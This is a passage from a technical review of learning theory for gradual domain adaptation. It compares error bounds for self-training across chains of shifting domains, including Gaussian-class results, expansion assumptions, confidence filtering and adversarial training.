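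Wang and colleagues treat hard labels as a small change to the training loss, which becomes $\ell(f(x), \mathrm{sign}(h(x)))$. This loss jumps when $h(x)$ crosses zero, so it is not Lipschitz in the old classifier's score, and the old classifier no longer has to minimise it. One could argue that the assumptions therefore exclude hard labels and that this counterexample does not refute the proposition, but hard-label self-training would still have no guarantee.

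Using raw scores as labels isn't sufficient. Suppose the same four groups are in their original positions, the old boundary is halfway between the groups at 0 and 1, and $b$ ranges from −2 to 2. Retraining with the ramp loss and the old scores as labels then raises the loss from 2.95% to 3.9%. The proof also requires that matching the old outputs be the only way to minimise the training loss.

The journal version by He and colleagues keeps the same step. The neural-network form of Theorem 1 also depends on it, because the proof uses Proposition 1 to get from the average loss over the chain back to $e_0$.

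The experiments also suggest that gradual self-training works best when the new model does not simply copy the old one. On rotated digits, Kumar and colleagues found an accuracy of 84% with hard labels and 44% with soft labels. On Portraits, the figures were 83% and 80%. They also switched off dropout and batch normalisation, which should make it easier for a network to reproduce its own pseudo-labels, and accuracy fell from 87% to 55% with 20,000 digit images. Dropout and early stopping are also important for success, according to He and colleagues.

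### A weaker bound that holds for hard labels

A bound for hard labels can still use the average shift. It follows from combining Lemma 1 with the argument that Kumar and colleagues use for a chain without shift. The papers do not contain this combination, so the full derivation follows.

We use the ramp loss, and let $K$ be the larger of $R$ and 1. As before, $U(h)$ is the loss of $h$ against its own predicted labels, roughly the share of examples near its decision boundary. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from domain $t-1$ to domain $t$.

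1. At the start, $U(h_0)$ is at most $e_0$.
2. When the data shift, the loss of the current classifier rises by at most $K\Delta_t$, by Lemma 1. $U$ also rises by at most $K\Delta_t$, because the ramp loss of $|h(x)|$ changes no faster than $h(x)$ does.
3. Retraining increases $U$ by at most the sampling term $c_n$.
4. Retraining increases the loss against the true labels by at most $c_n$ plus the value of $U$ just before it.

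Before the retraining in domain $t$, $U$ is therefore at most $e_0 + K(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t) + (t-1)c_n$. Adding up the increases in loss over all $T$ steps, and replacing each partial sum of shifts by the total, gives

$$e_T \;\le\; (T+1)\left(e_0 + K\,T\Delta + \frac{T c_n}{2}\right).$$

Without shift and with unlimited data, this bound reduces to the $(T+1)e_0$ bound that Kumar and colleagues proved. When $T = 1$, the loss can at most double under this bound, and it almost doubles in the no-shift example, so the factor of $T+1$ is nearly tight in that case.

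For a fixed average shift, the bound grows quadratically in $T$. Exponential growth over a long chain therefore requires the total shift to grow exponentially too, as it does in the worst case. This answers the question at the start of this section without Proposition 1. A shift can still bring new examples close to the boundary, but the average shift limits how many.

In the worst-case chain, the sum before the last simplification bounds the error at 2.5% after one step, 12% after four and 51% after eight. The true error after eight steps is 8.5%. The sum passes 100% at step 10, while the exponential bound is already vacuous after one step.

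The new bound doesn't require a margin condition or a good classifier in every domain, and it allows the label proportions to change. However, it is $T+1$ times the bound for the unadapted model, plus sampling error, so it can't show that adaptation helps either.

### Which bound to use

Lemma 1 is correct and is the most useful part of the additive analysis. Unlike the exponential bound, it applies to losses other than the ramp loss and remains informative when a few examples move far from one domain to the next.

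The lemma is probably most useful for deciding how long one can use a model without updating it. With $R = 1$ and a source loss of 2%, the loss stays below 10% until the total shift reaches 0.08, whatever form the shift takes. Wang and colleagues suggest applying their results to transfer learning, robustness and group fairness. That seems reasonable for Lemma 1, but Proposition 1 would need the extra assumption about the loss.

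The bounds are hard to rank because they depend on different features of a shift. All the cases below have $R = 1$, $\alpha^* = 0$ and unlimited data. The initial error $e_0$ is 1% in every row except the last, where it is 0. The hard-label column uses the simplified formula.

| Case | Exponential bound | Lemma 1, unadapted model | Hard labels, average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, every example moves half a margin | 4% | 51% | 102% |
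| One step, 1% of examples move half a margin | 4% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Ten steps without any shift | 1,024% | 1% | 11% |
| Two points per domain, two steps | 0% | 133% | 400% |

The exponential bound is tighter when every example moves a little and the chain is short. The bounds based on average shift are tighter when few examples move, or when the chain is long and the total shift is small. When both the exponential bound and the hard-label bound apply, the smaller one can be used. But only the exponential bound can fall below the loss of the unadapted model.

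## Data conditions under which error does not compound

Stronger conditions on the data can rule out chains like the earlier worst case. Under some of these conditions, the error stays below a fixed level no matter how long the chain is.

### Separable domains and unlimited data

The exponential bound already implies that the loss stays at zero for any $T$ in the simplest case, where the source model and the best classifier in every domain have zero ramp loss, unlabelled data are unlimited and every step is shorter than the margin.

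This guarantee holds only when the source loss is exactly zero. With $\beta = 4$, even a source loss of $10^{-6}$ pushes the exponential bound above 100% at the tenth step.

Unlabelled data can show that these conditions fail, but not that they hold. If the old classifier had zero loss and no example moved further than $s$, every new example must have a score of at least $1 - sR$ in absolute value. A smaller score therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. The absence of smaller scores proves little, though. In the example with two points per domain, the source model's scores are ±1/3 in both domain 1, where all its labels are right, and domain 2, where they are all wrong.

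### Two round Gaussian classes

Kumar and colleagues also prove a result for classes that overlap, so that no classifier is perfect. In domain $t$, the positive examples follow a normal distribution centred at $\mu_t$ and the negative ones follow a normal distribution centred at $-\mu_t$. Both distributions have standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in every direction. A classifier is a vector $w$ that labels $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$, with no intercept. The best one is the unit vector pointing towards the positive centre, $w^*_t = \mu_t/\|\mu_t\|$.

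Let $\mu_{\min}$ be a lower limit on the distance from each centre to the midpoint. (The paper writes $B$ for it.) Theorem 4.1 assumes that

- $\|\mu_t\| \ge \mu_{\min}$ in every domain,
- $\|\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t\| \le \mu_{\min}/4$ at every step,
- $\|w_0 - w^*_0\| \le 1/4$, which for vectors of length 1 is an angle of about 14 degrees,
- the learner knows the exact distribution of the unlabelled inputs in each domain.

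The conclusion is that $w_T = w^*_T$ exactly, for any $T$.

At each step the learner picks the $w$ that minimises $U(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\phi(|w \cdot x|)$ among vectors of length at most 1 that lie within 1/2 of the previous classifier. $U$ is the loss of a classifier against its own predictions, as in the proof for chains without shift. The function $\phi$ can be the ramp loss or any other continuous function that never increases and is strictly decreasing between 0 and 1.

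The limit on the shift keeps the old classifier close to the new best direction. If a centre is at least $\mu_{\min}$ from the midpoint and moves by at most $\mu_{\min}/4$, the best direction changes by at most 1/4. The old classifier is within 1/4 of the old best direction, so it is within 1/2 of the new one.

The last step is to show that the new best direction, $w^*_t$, has the lowest $U$ in that region. Kumar and colleagues do this by pairing mirror-image points, but a shorter argument also works. For any $w$ of length 1, the score $w \cdot x$ is normally distributed with mean $\pm\, w \cdot \mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, so the direction of $w$ affects $U$ only through $|w \cdot \mu_t|$. The larger this is, the further the scores tend to be from zero and the lower $U$ is. It is largest at $w^*_t$ and $-w^*_t$, but $-w^*_t$ reverses every label and lies outside the search region.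 Vectors shorter than length 1 shrink the scores toward zero, which raises $U$.

So the old classifier determines only which of two opposite directions the new one takes, and the data determine the rest. An initial tilt of 14 degrees disappears completely at the first step, so the error it caused is not carried forward. The only remaining error is what the overlap makes unavoidable, which depends only on the target domain. It is 2.3% if the centres are two standard deviations from the midpoint and 16% if they are one.

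The theorem allows a large total shift. At a constant distance from the midpoint, the best direction can turn by 14 degrees per step, so the two classes can trade places after 13 steps. The theorem also puts no limit on how $\sigma_t$ changes. The exponential bound does not cover even a slight change, because stretching a normal distribution moves its far tails arbitrarily far and makes the Wasserstein-infinity distance infinite.

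Keeping the error low depends heavily on the clouds being round. Suppose the centres are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first axis and 10 along the second. The best direction, $(1,0)$, has an error of 2.3% and, with the ramp loss, $U \approx 0.19$. Turning it by 29 degrees, the most that the search region allows, lowers $U$ to about 0.08, because the long axis now produces large scores, but raises the error to 43%. Self-training would therefore move a classifier away from the best direction even without any shift.

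### The learner in the theorem and real self-training

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of $U$, a function with several local minima. Kumar and colleagues write that earlier work shows only that self-training lowers $U$, and they leave whether it reaches the minimum to future research. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes an analysis that partly answers this question for linear models that start from a few labelled examples and then self-train by gradient descent. Given conditions on the starting point and the amount of unlabelled data, these models converge to the correct classifier, but the survey's summary does not mention shifting domains.

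For one simple update rule, the effect of the old classifier is easy to calculate. Multiply each input by its pseudo-label and use the average as the new direction. With unlimited data, this average is

$$(1-2q)\,\mu_t + 2\sigma_t f(a)\, w_{t-1}, \qquad a = \frac{w_{t-1}\cdot\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $w_{t-1}$ has length 1, $q$ is the share of wrong pseudo-labels and $f$ is the standard normal density. The old direction keeps some weight, so recovery is no longer exact. But with centres two standard deviations from the midpoint, one round reduces a tilt of 14 degrees to 0.9. If the best direction turns by another 14 degrees before every round, the tilt after retraining still stays below 1 degree forever. The exact recovery in Theorem 4.1 is an idealisation, then, but the absence of accumulation does not depend on it.

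Unlike most conditions in this theory, roundness is easy to test without labels. When the classes are equally common, the unlabelled inputs have variance $\sigma_t^2$ in every direction except along $\mu_t$, where it is $\sigma_t^2 + \|\mu_t\|^2$. A learner can therefore estimate the axis, the spread and the distance between the centres, and track all three along the chain. It cannot tell which end of the axis is the positive class, so it would not notice if the classes suddenly swapped. Photographs would fail the test because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

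### The compatibility measure

In *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024) look for a general property that determines whether error grows. They assume that every domain belongs to a known class of distributions, $\mathcal{G}$. Their algorithm pseudo-labels a domain, as plain self-training does, but then chooses the classifier whose worst error is lowest over all distributions in $\mathcal{G}$ within a certain distance of the pseudo-labeled distribution.

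The distance $W$ between two distributions is the average distance that inputs move plus a charge of $\kappa$ for every label that changes (the paper writes $\lambda$). Let $\Delta_{\max}$ be the largest such distance between consecutive domains. A function $g$ is a compatibility function if, for every radius $u$ and every distribution $P_0$ in $\mathcal{G}$,

$$g(u) \;\ge\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \;\sup_{P \in \mathcal{G},\; W(P,P_0) \le u} \mathrm{Err}(h,P).$$

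The best classifier that can be chosen from full knowledge of $P_0$ alone has error at most $g(u)$ on every distribution in $\mathcal{G}$ within distance $u$ of $P_0$.

Let $q_t$ be the guaranteed limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels in domain $t$. Theorem 2.3, for unlimited data, amounts to applying one inequality repeatedly:

$$q_{t+1} \;\le\; g(2\kappa q_t + \Delta_{\max}).$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Wrong pseudo-labels place the pseudo-labelled data at most $\kappa q_t$ from the true domain $t$, and domain $t+1$ is at most $\Delta_{\max}$ further away. A ball of radius $\kappa q_t + \Delta_{\max}$ around the pseudo-labelled data therefore contains domain $t+1$, and the algorithm minimises the worst error over that ball. Every distribution in the ball lies within $2\kappa q_t + \Delta_{\max}$ of the true domain $t$, so $g$ at that radius limits the worst error.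 (The paper also allows powers of the distance above 1, for which this triangle inequality fails.)

The slope of $g$ determines whether the error bound compounds. If $g(u) = \alpha + au$, each step multiplies the bound by $2\kappa a$ and adds $\alpha + a\Delta_{\max}$. If the bound starts at 2% and the added amount is also 2%, the bound passes 100% at the ninth domain when $2\kappa a = 1.5$, grows linearly to 18% by that domain when $2\kappa a = 1$, and never exceeds 6% when $2\kappa a = 2/3$. Corollary 2.4 covers the last case. If $g(u) \le \alpha + u/(3\kappa)$, the final error is at most $3\alpha + \Delta_{\max}/\kappa$ for any $T$.

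The measure $g$ proposed by Saberi and colleagues gives only upper bounds on the error, and a bound can grow while the error does not. Their claim that it fully characterises how error propagates is therefore too strong.

The growth factor can be below 2 only if $\mathcal{G}$ excludes some distributions. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains all distributions, flipping the labels of a share $u/\kappa$ of the examples shifts the distribution by $u$ and can raise any classifier's error by $u/\kappa$. The slope is then at least $1/\kappa$ and the growth factor at least 2, which is also the minimum for $\beta$ in the exponential bound.

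Hard margins between the classes do not prevent this, although the paper suggests that they make $g$ zero for small radii. For example, most negatives could be at −1, most positives at 1, and a group making up 1% of the data at 0. The gap between the classes is 1 whether this group is positive or negative. The two versions are only $0.01\kappa$ apart, and every classifier gets the group wrong in one of them. A useful $\mathcal{G}$ must therefore stop small groups from changing independently of the rest.

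### The measure for Gaussian classes

Round Gaussian classes are that rigid, because their centre is the only thing that can change. Saberi and colleagues use the same setting as Theorem 4.1, with equally common classes and a fixed $\sigma$. A shift of $u$ can move the centre by at most $2u$, leaving aside the possibility that the classes swap. The classifier that was best before the shift then still has at least $\|\mu_0\| - 2u$ between the boundary and each centre, where $\mu_0$ is the old centre. Its error is at most $e^{-(\|\mu_0\|-2u)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, and so

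$$g(u) \;\le\; e^{-\mu_{\min}^2/(18\sigma^2)} \qquad \text{for } u \le \mu_{\min}/3.$$

This function is flat, so earlier errors don't affect the bound. By Theorem 3.1, the final error has the same upper limit for any $T$ if every step is at most $\mu_{\min}/3$. That limit is 14% when $\mu_{\min} = 6\sigma$, where the best classifier errs about once in a billion examples, and 0.4% when $\mu_{\min} = 10\sigma$.

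The theorem needs two corrections. The recursion evaluates $g$ at $2\kappa q_t + \Delta_{\max}$, so this sum, not just $\Delta_{\max}$, must stay below $\mu_{\min}/3$. The proof in the appendix allows the sum to reach $\mu_{\min}/2$, where the argument guarantees nothing better than guessing. Slightly shorter steps fix this. For $\mu_{\min} = \kappa = 10\sigma$, the longest allowed step falls from $3.33\sigma$ to $3.26\sigma$.

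The theorem as printed also allows $\kappa = 0$, in which case swapping every label counts as no shift. The appendix notes this problem and guarantees only that either the final classifier or its exact opposite has low error. One labelled example from the target then identifies the right one with high probability.

With finite data, the algorithm estimates each centre by averaging inputs times pseudo-labels, as in the simple rule above. In $d$ dimensions, the sampling term in Theorem 3.3 is

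$$\Big(\frac{d\log(2T/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4} \sum_{i=1}^{T} k^i, \qquad k = \frac{4\mu_{\min}^2}{\sigma^2}\, e^{-\mu_{\min}^2/(18\sigma^2)}.$$

The sum stays bounded at $\mu_{\min} = 11\sigma$, where $k$ is 0.58, but grows exponentially at $10\sigma$, where $k$ is 1.55. The classes practically never overlap in either case. Even at $11\sigma$, the paper's corollary requires 2.3 million examples per domain to guarantee an error of 24% with 100 coordinates and ten steps.

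Theorem 4.5 covers a broader class, in which the density of each category is smooth enough that a shift must move neighbouring examples together. This rules out the earlier worst case, where some of the positives move away from the rest. The slope of $g$ is then proportional to the lowest achievable error $\alpha$, and a modified algorithm has a final error of order $\alpha + \Delta_{\max}$ for any $T$.

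Compatibility is harder to check than roundness. It must hold for every distribution in $\mathcal{G}$, so someone with only unlabelled data can at most look for signs that the domains seen so far don't belong to $\mathcal{G}$. The algorithm also needs $\Delta_{\max}$ as an input, and this distance depends on the true labels.

### Expansion: neighbours that correct each other

A different kind of condition lets retraining repair wrong pseudo-labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* assumes that each class is well connected. Two examples are neighbours if the balls of radius $r$ around them overlap. A class has $(a,c)$-expansion if every subset $V$ that contains at most a share $a$ of it has a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ that is at least $c$ times as large, or else covers the whole class:

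$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \;\ge\; \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of class $i$. A mislabelled group then cannot be isolated, because it has many neighbours of the same class outside it. In high dimensions, a tiny radius is enough for this. For round Gaussians with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$ in each of $d$ coordinates, a radius of $1/(2\sqrt d)$ gives $c = 1.5$ for subsets of up to half the class, and tripling the radius gives $c = 6$ for subsets of up to 16% of the class.

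Besides fitting the pseudo-labels, the retraining penalises a classifier for every example whose predicted label changes somewhere within distance $r$.

The condition for a step to reduce the error is easiest to derive with two classes and a perfectly consistent classifier, one that never changes its prediction within a ball. Suppose the classes are far enough apart that the true labelling is also perfectly consistent. Let $q$ be the share of examples with wrong pseudo-labels, and let $V$ be the part of these examples that the new classifier still gets wrong. Let $D$ be the share of examples with correct pseudo-labels that the new classifier gets wrong.

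1. The true labelling disagrees with the pseudo-labels on a share $q$. The new classifier fits at least as well, so it disagrees on at most $q$.
2. It disagrees on the $D$ examples it has spoiled and on the $q - P(V)$ it has corrected. Hence $D + q - P(V) \le q$, which means $D \le P(V)$.
3. By consistency, every same-class neighbour of $V$ also gets the wrong label. By expansion these neighbours make up at least $c\,P(V)$, and at most $q$ of them had wrong pseudo-labels. Hence $D \ge c\,P(V) - q$.
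4. Together, these give $P(V) \le q/(c-1)$. The new error is $P(V) + D \le 2P(V)$, so it is at most $2q/(c-1)$.

The error shrinks whenever $c > 3$. The general result, Theorem 4.3, allows a share $\nu$ of examples that lie too close to another class:

$$\mathrm{Err}(h') \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,q + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\nu.$$

This guarantees an improvement only while $q$ is above $2c\nu/(c-3)$, which is $4\nu$ for $c = 6$. The theorem also requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class be wrong, and that $c$ be at most one divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class.

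The theorem covers one round of retraining, but it extends easily to a chain when $\nu = 0$. Suppose that training enforces perfect consistency, that no example moves further than $r$ within its class, and that label proportions stay fixed. Every example then keeps its predicted label as it moves, so the old error carries over to the new domain unchanged, and retraining multiplies it by at most $2/(c-1)$. With $c = 6$, an error of 10% in each class falls to at most 4%, then 1.6%, then 0.6%. The corresponding factor in the exponential bound is $2/(1-sR)$. The 2 has a similar origin in both factors, since the examples that stay wrong can make an equal number of others wrong, but when classes are well connected, $c-1$ is larger than 2 and the error shrinks. In the worst-case chain, the mislabelled group at −0.49 has no neighbours nearby, so $c = 1$ for small radii and this result does not apply.

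### Connecting the source to the target

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applies expansion to source and target together. The paper divides each class into subpopulations, such as breeds of dog, and assumes that the source and target parts of each subpopulation form one well-connected set. The source model, called the teacher, can be wrong about the entire target, but on every source subpopulation it must give the correct label more often than any other, by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The learner looks for a classifier that agrees with the teacher on the source as much as possible while being inconsistent on at most a share $\nu$ of the combined data.

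If sets of up to half of each subpopulation expand by a factor $c > 1$, Theorem 2.1 gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \max\!\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\, 3\Big)\,\frac{8\tau\nu}{\gamma},$$

where $\tau$ limits how much more common a subpopulation can be in the target than in the source. The teacher's error rate does not appear. With two classes and $\gamma = 0.5$, the teacher can mislabel a quarter of every source subpopulation, and the bound on the target is still 4.8% for $c = 2$, $\tau = 1$ and $\nu = 0.1\%$. Consistency forces nearly all of a connected set to share one label, so the teacher only has to win a majority vote.

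When source and target are not connected directly, other unlabelled data can connect them. Cai and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case, and intermediate domains are an obvious source of such data. Pooling all $T+1$ domains in equal parts replaces the 8 in the bound with $4(T+1)$. The bound then grows linearly with the length of the chain, but this factor multiplies $\nu$, not the source model's error. Pooling also requires each connected set to keep one label throughout. It therefore fails for the Gaussian classes that trade places, which a learner can follow only by taking the domains in order.

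Expansion is the hardest of these conditions to verify because it is a property of the whole distribution, and a finite sample never has it. In the Gaussian example with 100 dimensions and the smaller radius, neighbours are at most 0.1 apart, while two typical examples of the same class are about 1.4 apart. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* therefore tests the assumption on images from BigGAN, an image generator that can produce as many as needed. A search through everything the generator can produce found correctly classified images much closer to misclassified ones than the nearest images in a sample of 100,000. This makes expansion plausible for natural images, but the test covered only one generator's output.

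Experiments can also support the assumption indirectly. Cai and colleagues trained with a consistency method on an image task whose source and target contain different subtypes of the same categories, and target accuracy rose from 57% to 73%. One can also measure a classifier's consistency on unlabelled data by perturbing each input and counting the predictions that change. A low count does not show that the predictions are correct, because a classifier that gives an entire isolated cluster the same wrong label is perfectly consistent there.

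## Filtering, robust training and extra labels

A learner that cannot choose its data can still change how it trains. Kumar and colleagues filtered out low-confidence examples in their experiments but left this step out of their theorems. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, by Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026), develops a theory of such filters.

### Coverage and pseudo-label error

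Heidarizadeh and colleagues bound the excess target risk, which is how far the final error exceeds the best achievable error. Their bound has separate terms for coverage, pseudo-label error on the accepted examples, domain shift, sample size and regularisation. Coverage is the share of a domain's examples that the filter accepts, or $1-\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the share it rejects. Let $q_A$ be the share of wrong pseudo-labels among the accepted examples ($\varepsilon_k$ in the paper, for round $k$).

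The proof of the exponential bound gives a simplified version of this for the ramp loss. (It is not the paper's own theorem.) On the accepted examples, wrong pseudo-labels count twice, as before. On the rejected ones, the new classifier's loss is at most 1. Therefore

$$L(h',Q) \;\le\; 2(1-\zeta)\,q_A + \zeta + \alpha^* + c_n.$$

Suppose 4% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and a filter that rejects 10% of the examples catches three quarters of the mistakes. The first two terms are then 2% + 10% = 12%, compared with 8% without a filter. The filter lowers this bound only if more than half of the rejected examples have wrong labels. With two classes, this never happens if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Such a classifier picks the likelier class, so it is right at least half the time even on its least confident examples.

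The error that the coverage penalty $\zeta$ allows for can actually occur. An example is the number-line chain from the worst case, but with 9% of the data moving from 1 to 0.5 in the first step instead of 0.5%. Ordinary retraining would correct the mislabelled 1% and make no errors afterwards. A filter that rejects 10% discards exactly the mislabelled group and the moving slice, because they are closest to the boundary. Every remaining label is right, but the old boundary fits them with zero loss, so the learner may keep it. In the next step the slice crosses the boundary and the error reaches 10%, which is what the formula allows.

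On real data, rejected examples usually have accepted neighbours of the same class, and the new classifier gets many of them right. If its average loss on the rejected examples is 0.3, filtering helps once 15% of them have wrong labels. Shi and Liu (2023) found in *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that ordinary gradual self-training became less accurate when they filtered less, so the penalty for filtering in their experiments was probably well below $\zeta$.

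### What a fixed percentile controls

A filter can use a fixed confidence threshold or keep a fixed percentile, such as the most confident 90%. In the example with two points per domain, the source model's scores fall from 1 to 1/3 in domain 1. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject every example in that domain, although all the labels are right, while training would continue with a percentile filter. A percentile filter guarantees the coverage in advance but not $q_A$, because it accepts 90% of the examples even if their labels are bad.

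Something else has to limit $q_A$, and Heidarizadeh and colleagues allow either calibration or a margin condition. If the model is calibrated, accepting only examples with at least 95% confidence keeps $q_A$ at or below 5%. A Tsybakov-type margin condition limits how many examples have two almost equally likely labels, and so how many a filter must reject to avoid them.

Under Kumar's assumptions, a margin filter can reject every mistake the shift introduces. If no example moves further than $s$, the filter can accept only examples whose score exceeds $sR$ in absolute value. The shift can change a score by at most $sR$, so an accepted example with a wrong label must have been on the wrong side of the boundary before the shift. The share of wrong labels that remain is therefore at most the old classifier's error. The factor $2/(1-sR)$ in the one-step bound falls to 2, which still counts inherited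 mistakes twice, but the bound gains the coverage penalty.

### When the terms grow only logarithmically

Heidarizadeh and colleagues state that, under mild conditions, both the coverage term and the pseudo-label term accumulate only logarithmically. Those conditions must rule out simply adding a fixed penalty each round, because the total would grow linearly. A 10% penalty would add up to 70% over seven rounds and 210% over 21. Logarithmic growth requires either that the penalty in round $k$ shrinks roughly like $1/k$, or that the penalties stay constant while the influence of older rounds on the final classifier fades at the same rate. In the first case, penalties of 10% in the first round, 5% in the second and so on total 26% after seven rounds and 36% after 21.

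Shrinking penalties ask a lot of the data. Suppose that the confidence is calibrated and that both $\zeta$ and $q_A$ must be at most $0.1/k$. By round 10, the classifier must be at least 99% sure of 99% of the examples, and it must be right about this. Its total error is then at most 1.5%. Two round Gaussian classes with centres two standard deviations from the midpoint never satisfy this, because even the best classifier has an error of 2.3%. (Overlap is less of an obstacle if $q_A$ counts disagreements with the best classifier instead of the true labels, which would suit a bound on excess risk.)

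Calibration can also largely replace the previous classifier's loss in the proof of the exponential bound. In that proof, the previous loss limits the number of wrong pseudo-labels, so errors carry over from one step to the next. If calibration limits $q_A$ directly, the previous loss no longer matters, and the error bound stops multiplying at each step. But this requires the classifier to remain calibrated after several rounds of training on partly wrong labels.

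### A confidently wrong classifier

In a test of this, half the data is at −10 with label −1, 48% is at 1 with label +1, and 2% is at −3 with label +1. $R = 1$, the model's boundary is at 0, and data is unlimited. The model misclassifies the points at −3, and their scores are three times as large in magnitude as those of the other positives. A boundary at −5 would classify every point correctly, so $\alpha^* = 0$.

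| Share kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Bound | Error after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 14% | 2% |
| 52% | 3.8% | 52% | up to 50% |

The filter discards only correct labels, so a stricter filter makes the training data worse. At 52% coverage, every remaining pseudo-label is −1, and a classifier that labels everything negative fits them perfectly. If the domains stop changing at this point, $q_A$ stays above 2% in every later round, and its sum over rounds grows linearly.

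Requiring calibration rules out this model if its confidence depends on the score, since the model is always wrong at −3. The model can still meet a coarser form of calibration by reporting 96% confidence for everything it labels negative, because 50 of those 52 percentage points are right. But then its confidence can't separate the mistakes from the correct labels. It's also impossible to check calibration in the new domain without labels.

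Better confidence scores can still help in practice. *Improving Self-Training Under Distribution Shifts via Anchored Confidence with Theoretical Guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) reports gains of 8% to 16% over self-training across several kinds of shift, and better calibration. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) combines confidence-based selection with weights in the loss, and uses a parameter between 0 and 1 to move training gradually from source to target.

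More elaborate thresholds may not be worth the added complexity. *CW-BASS v2* (2026), a paper on labelling image pixels, chooses a threshold for each class by minimising the retained noise plus a coverage penalty. This is the same trade-off as in the formula above, with an adjustable penalty per rejected example and a lower threshold for rare classes. The per-class thresholds did not help, but the paper tested training with few labels in a single domain, so this is only indirect evidence about chains.

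### Training on worst-case inputs

Shi and Liu keep the pseudo-labels but change how the next classifier trains on them. In adversarial self-training, the old classifier labels each input, and the new one trains on the version of that input, within a small distance $r$, that gives it the highest loss. The method is meant to protect against deliberate tampering, but it also improved accuracy on unaltered images.

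On digits rotated in 21 steps, ordinary gradual self-training reached 90.1%. Adversarial training throughout raised this to only 90.6%, but ordinary training for the first eight steps and adversarial training from the ninth raised it to 96.7%. Rejecting 5% of the examples instead of 10% gave 97.2%. On Portraits, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.8% with adversarial training throughout, and to 86.0% with the best settings. The improvement on the digits depends heavily on the step at which adversarial training starts, which Shi and Liu chose using validation data from the target domain. A learner without target labels could not choose it this way.

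Their Theorem 4.4 bounds one step. Let $\tilde L$ be the average ramp loss on worst-case inputs. Then, with high probability,

$$\tilde L(h',Q) \;\le\; \tilde L(h,P) + \gamma + J + d(P,Q) + \text{sampling term}.$$

- $\gamma$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any allowed classifier achieves against the pseudo-labels on $Q$.
- $J$ is the lowest sum of ordinary losses that a single classifier achieves on $P$ and $Q$ with true labels.
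- $d(P,Q)$ is the margin disparity discrepancy, the most by which any allowed classifier's disagreement with $h$ can rise between the two domains.

The proof bounds the share of wrong pseudo-labels by $\tilde L(h,P) + J + d(P,Q)$. The new classifier's loss against the pseudo-labels is at most $\gamma$ plus the sampling term, and switching to the true labels adds the share of wrong pseudo-labels to this bound. Shi and Liu add up the steps of the chain, so the source loss appears only once, with a coefficient of 1.

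This bound resembles the additive bound of Wang and colleagues, but $\gamma$ allows for an imperfect fit to the pseudo-labels, while the earlier proof assumes a perfect one. In Shi and Liu's experiments, the training error was small but never zero. In the example with groups of 2% and 1.9%, the loss rises to 3.9% without any shift. With $r = 0$, the new bound gives exactly that value, with 2% from the old loss and 1.9% from $\gamma$.

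The new bound doesn't rule out exponential growth, because $\gamma$ can grow. In the worst-case chain, $\gamma$ rises from 0.76% at step 1 to 8.3% at step 9. However, a learner can track $\gamma$, which is roughly the training loss, and can estimate $d$ from unlabelled data, so only $J$ depends on the missing labels.

### Why it can help with wrong labels

None of this explains the higher accuracy on unaltered images. Worst-case inputs can only increase $\tilde L(h,P)$ and $\gamma$, and they leave $J$ and $d$ unchanged, so they cannot improve the bound.

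Shi and Liu's second theorem bounds the true error by the worst-case error against the pseudo-labels plus a mismatch term that shrinks as $r$ grows. At $r = 0$, the mismatch is the difference between the true error and the error against the pseudo-labels. If the true error is the larger of the two, the bound already equals the true error, so increasing $r$ cannot tighten it for the same classifier.

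Their example has two Gaussian classes on a line, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The best boundary is at 0, but the old classifier has its boundary at $w$. Training to minimise the 0-1 error against the pseudo-labels returns $w$. Robust training also counts every example within $r$ of the new boundary as an error, because a perturbation of size up to $r$ can push it across. For a new boundary within $r$ of $w$, these are the only errors. Robust training therefore places the boundary at the centre of the emptiest window of width $2r$ that contains $w$, which moves it towards the sparse region between the classes. By Theorem 4.11, the boundary moves by $r$ towards 0, or all the way to 0 if $w$ is within $r$ of it.

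With centres at ±1, a standard deviation of 0.5, $w = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$, three rounds lower the error from 4.3% to 3.1%, 2.5% and then the optimal 2.3%. By the same rule, if the midpoint between the classes moves by less than $r$ at each step of a chain, the boundary catches up and stays with it for any $T$. If the midpoint moves by more than $r$, the boundary falls further behind by the difference each time, until the offset is too large for the theorem to apply.

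The comparison in this example makes adversarial training look somewhat better than it is, because it uses 0-1 error, which has no margin. The ramp loss already penalises boundaries that pass through crowded regions. Placing the boundary in an empty region also doesn't help when that region is in the wrong place. In the example with groups of 2% and 1.9%, adversarial training with $r = 0.5$ still misclassifies both groups.

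The experiments support the idea that wrong labels are what matters. When Shi and Liu compared the two kinds of training on identical pseudo-labels for a domain, adversarial training gave higher accuracy on that domain except at the very start of the chain, where almost all the labels were correct.

### True labels at every step

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study chains in which the intermediate domains have true labels. Let $\bar h$ be the classifier with the lowest average loss over the whole chain, $M$ the largest possible loss and $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest Wasserstein-$p$ shift in one step. Their Theorem 4.1 is, in essence,

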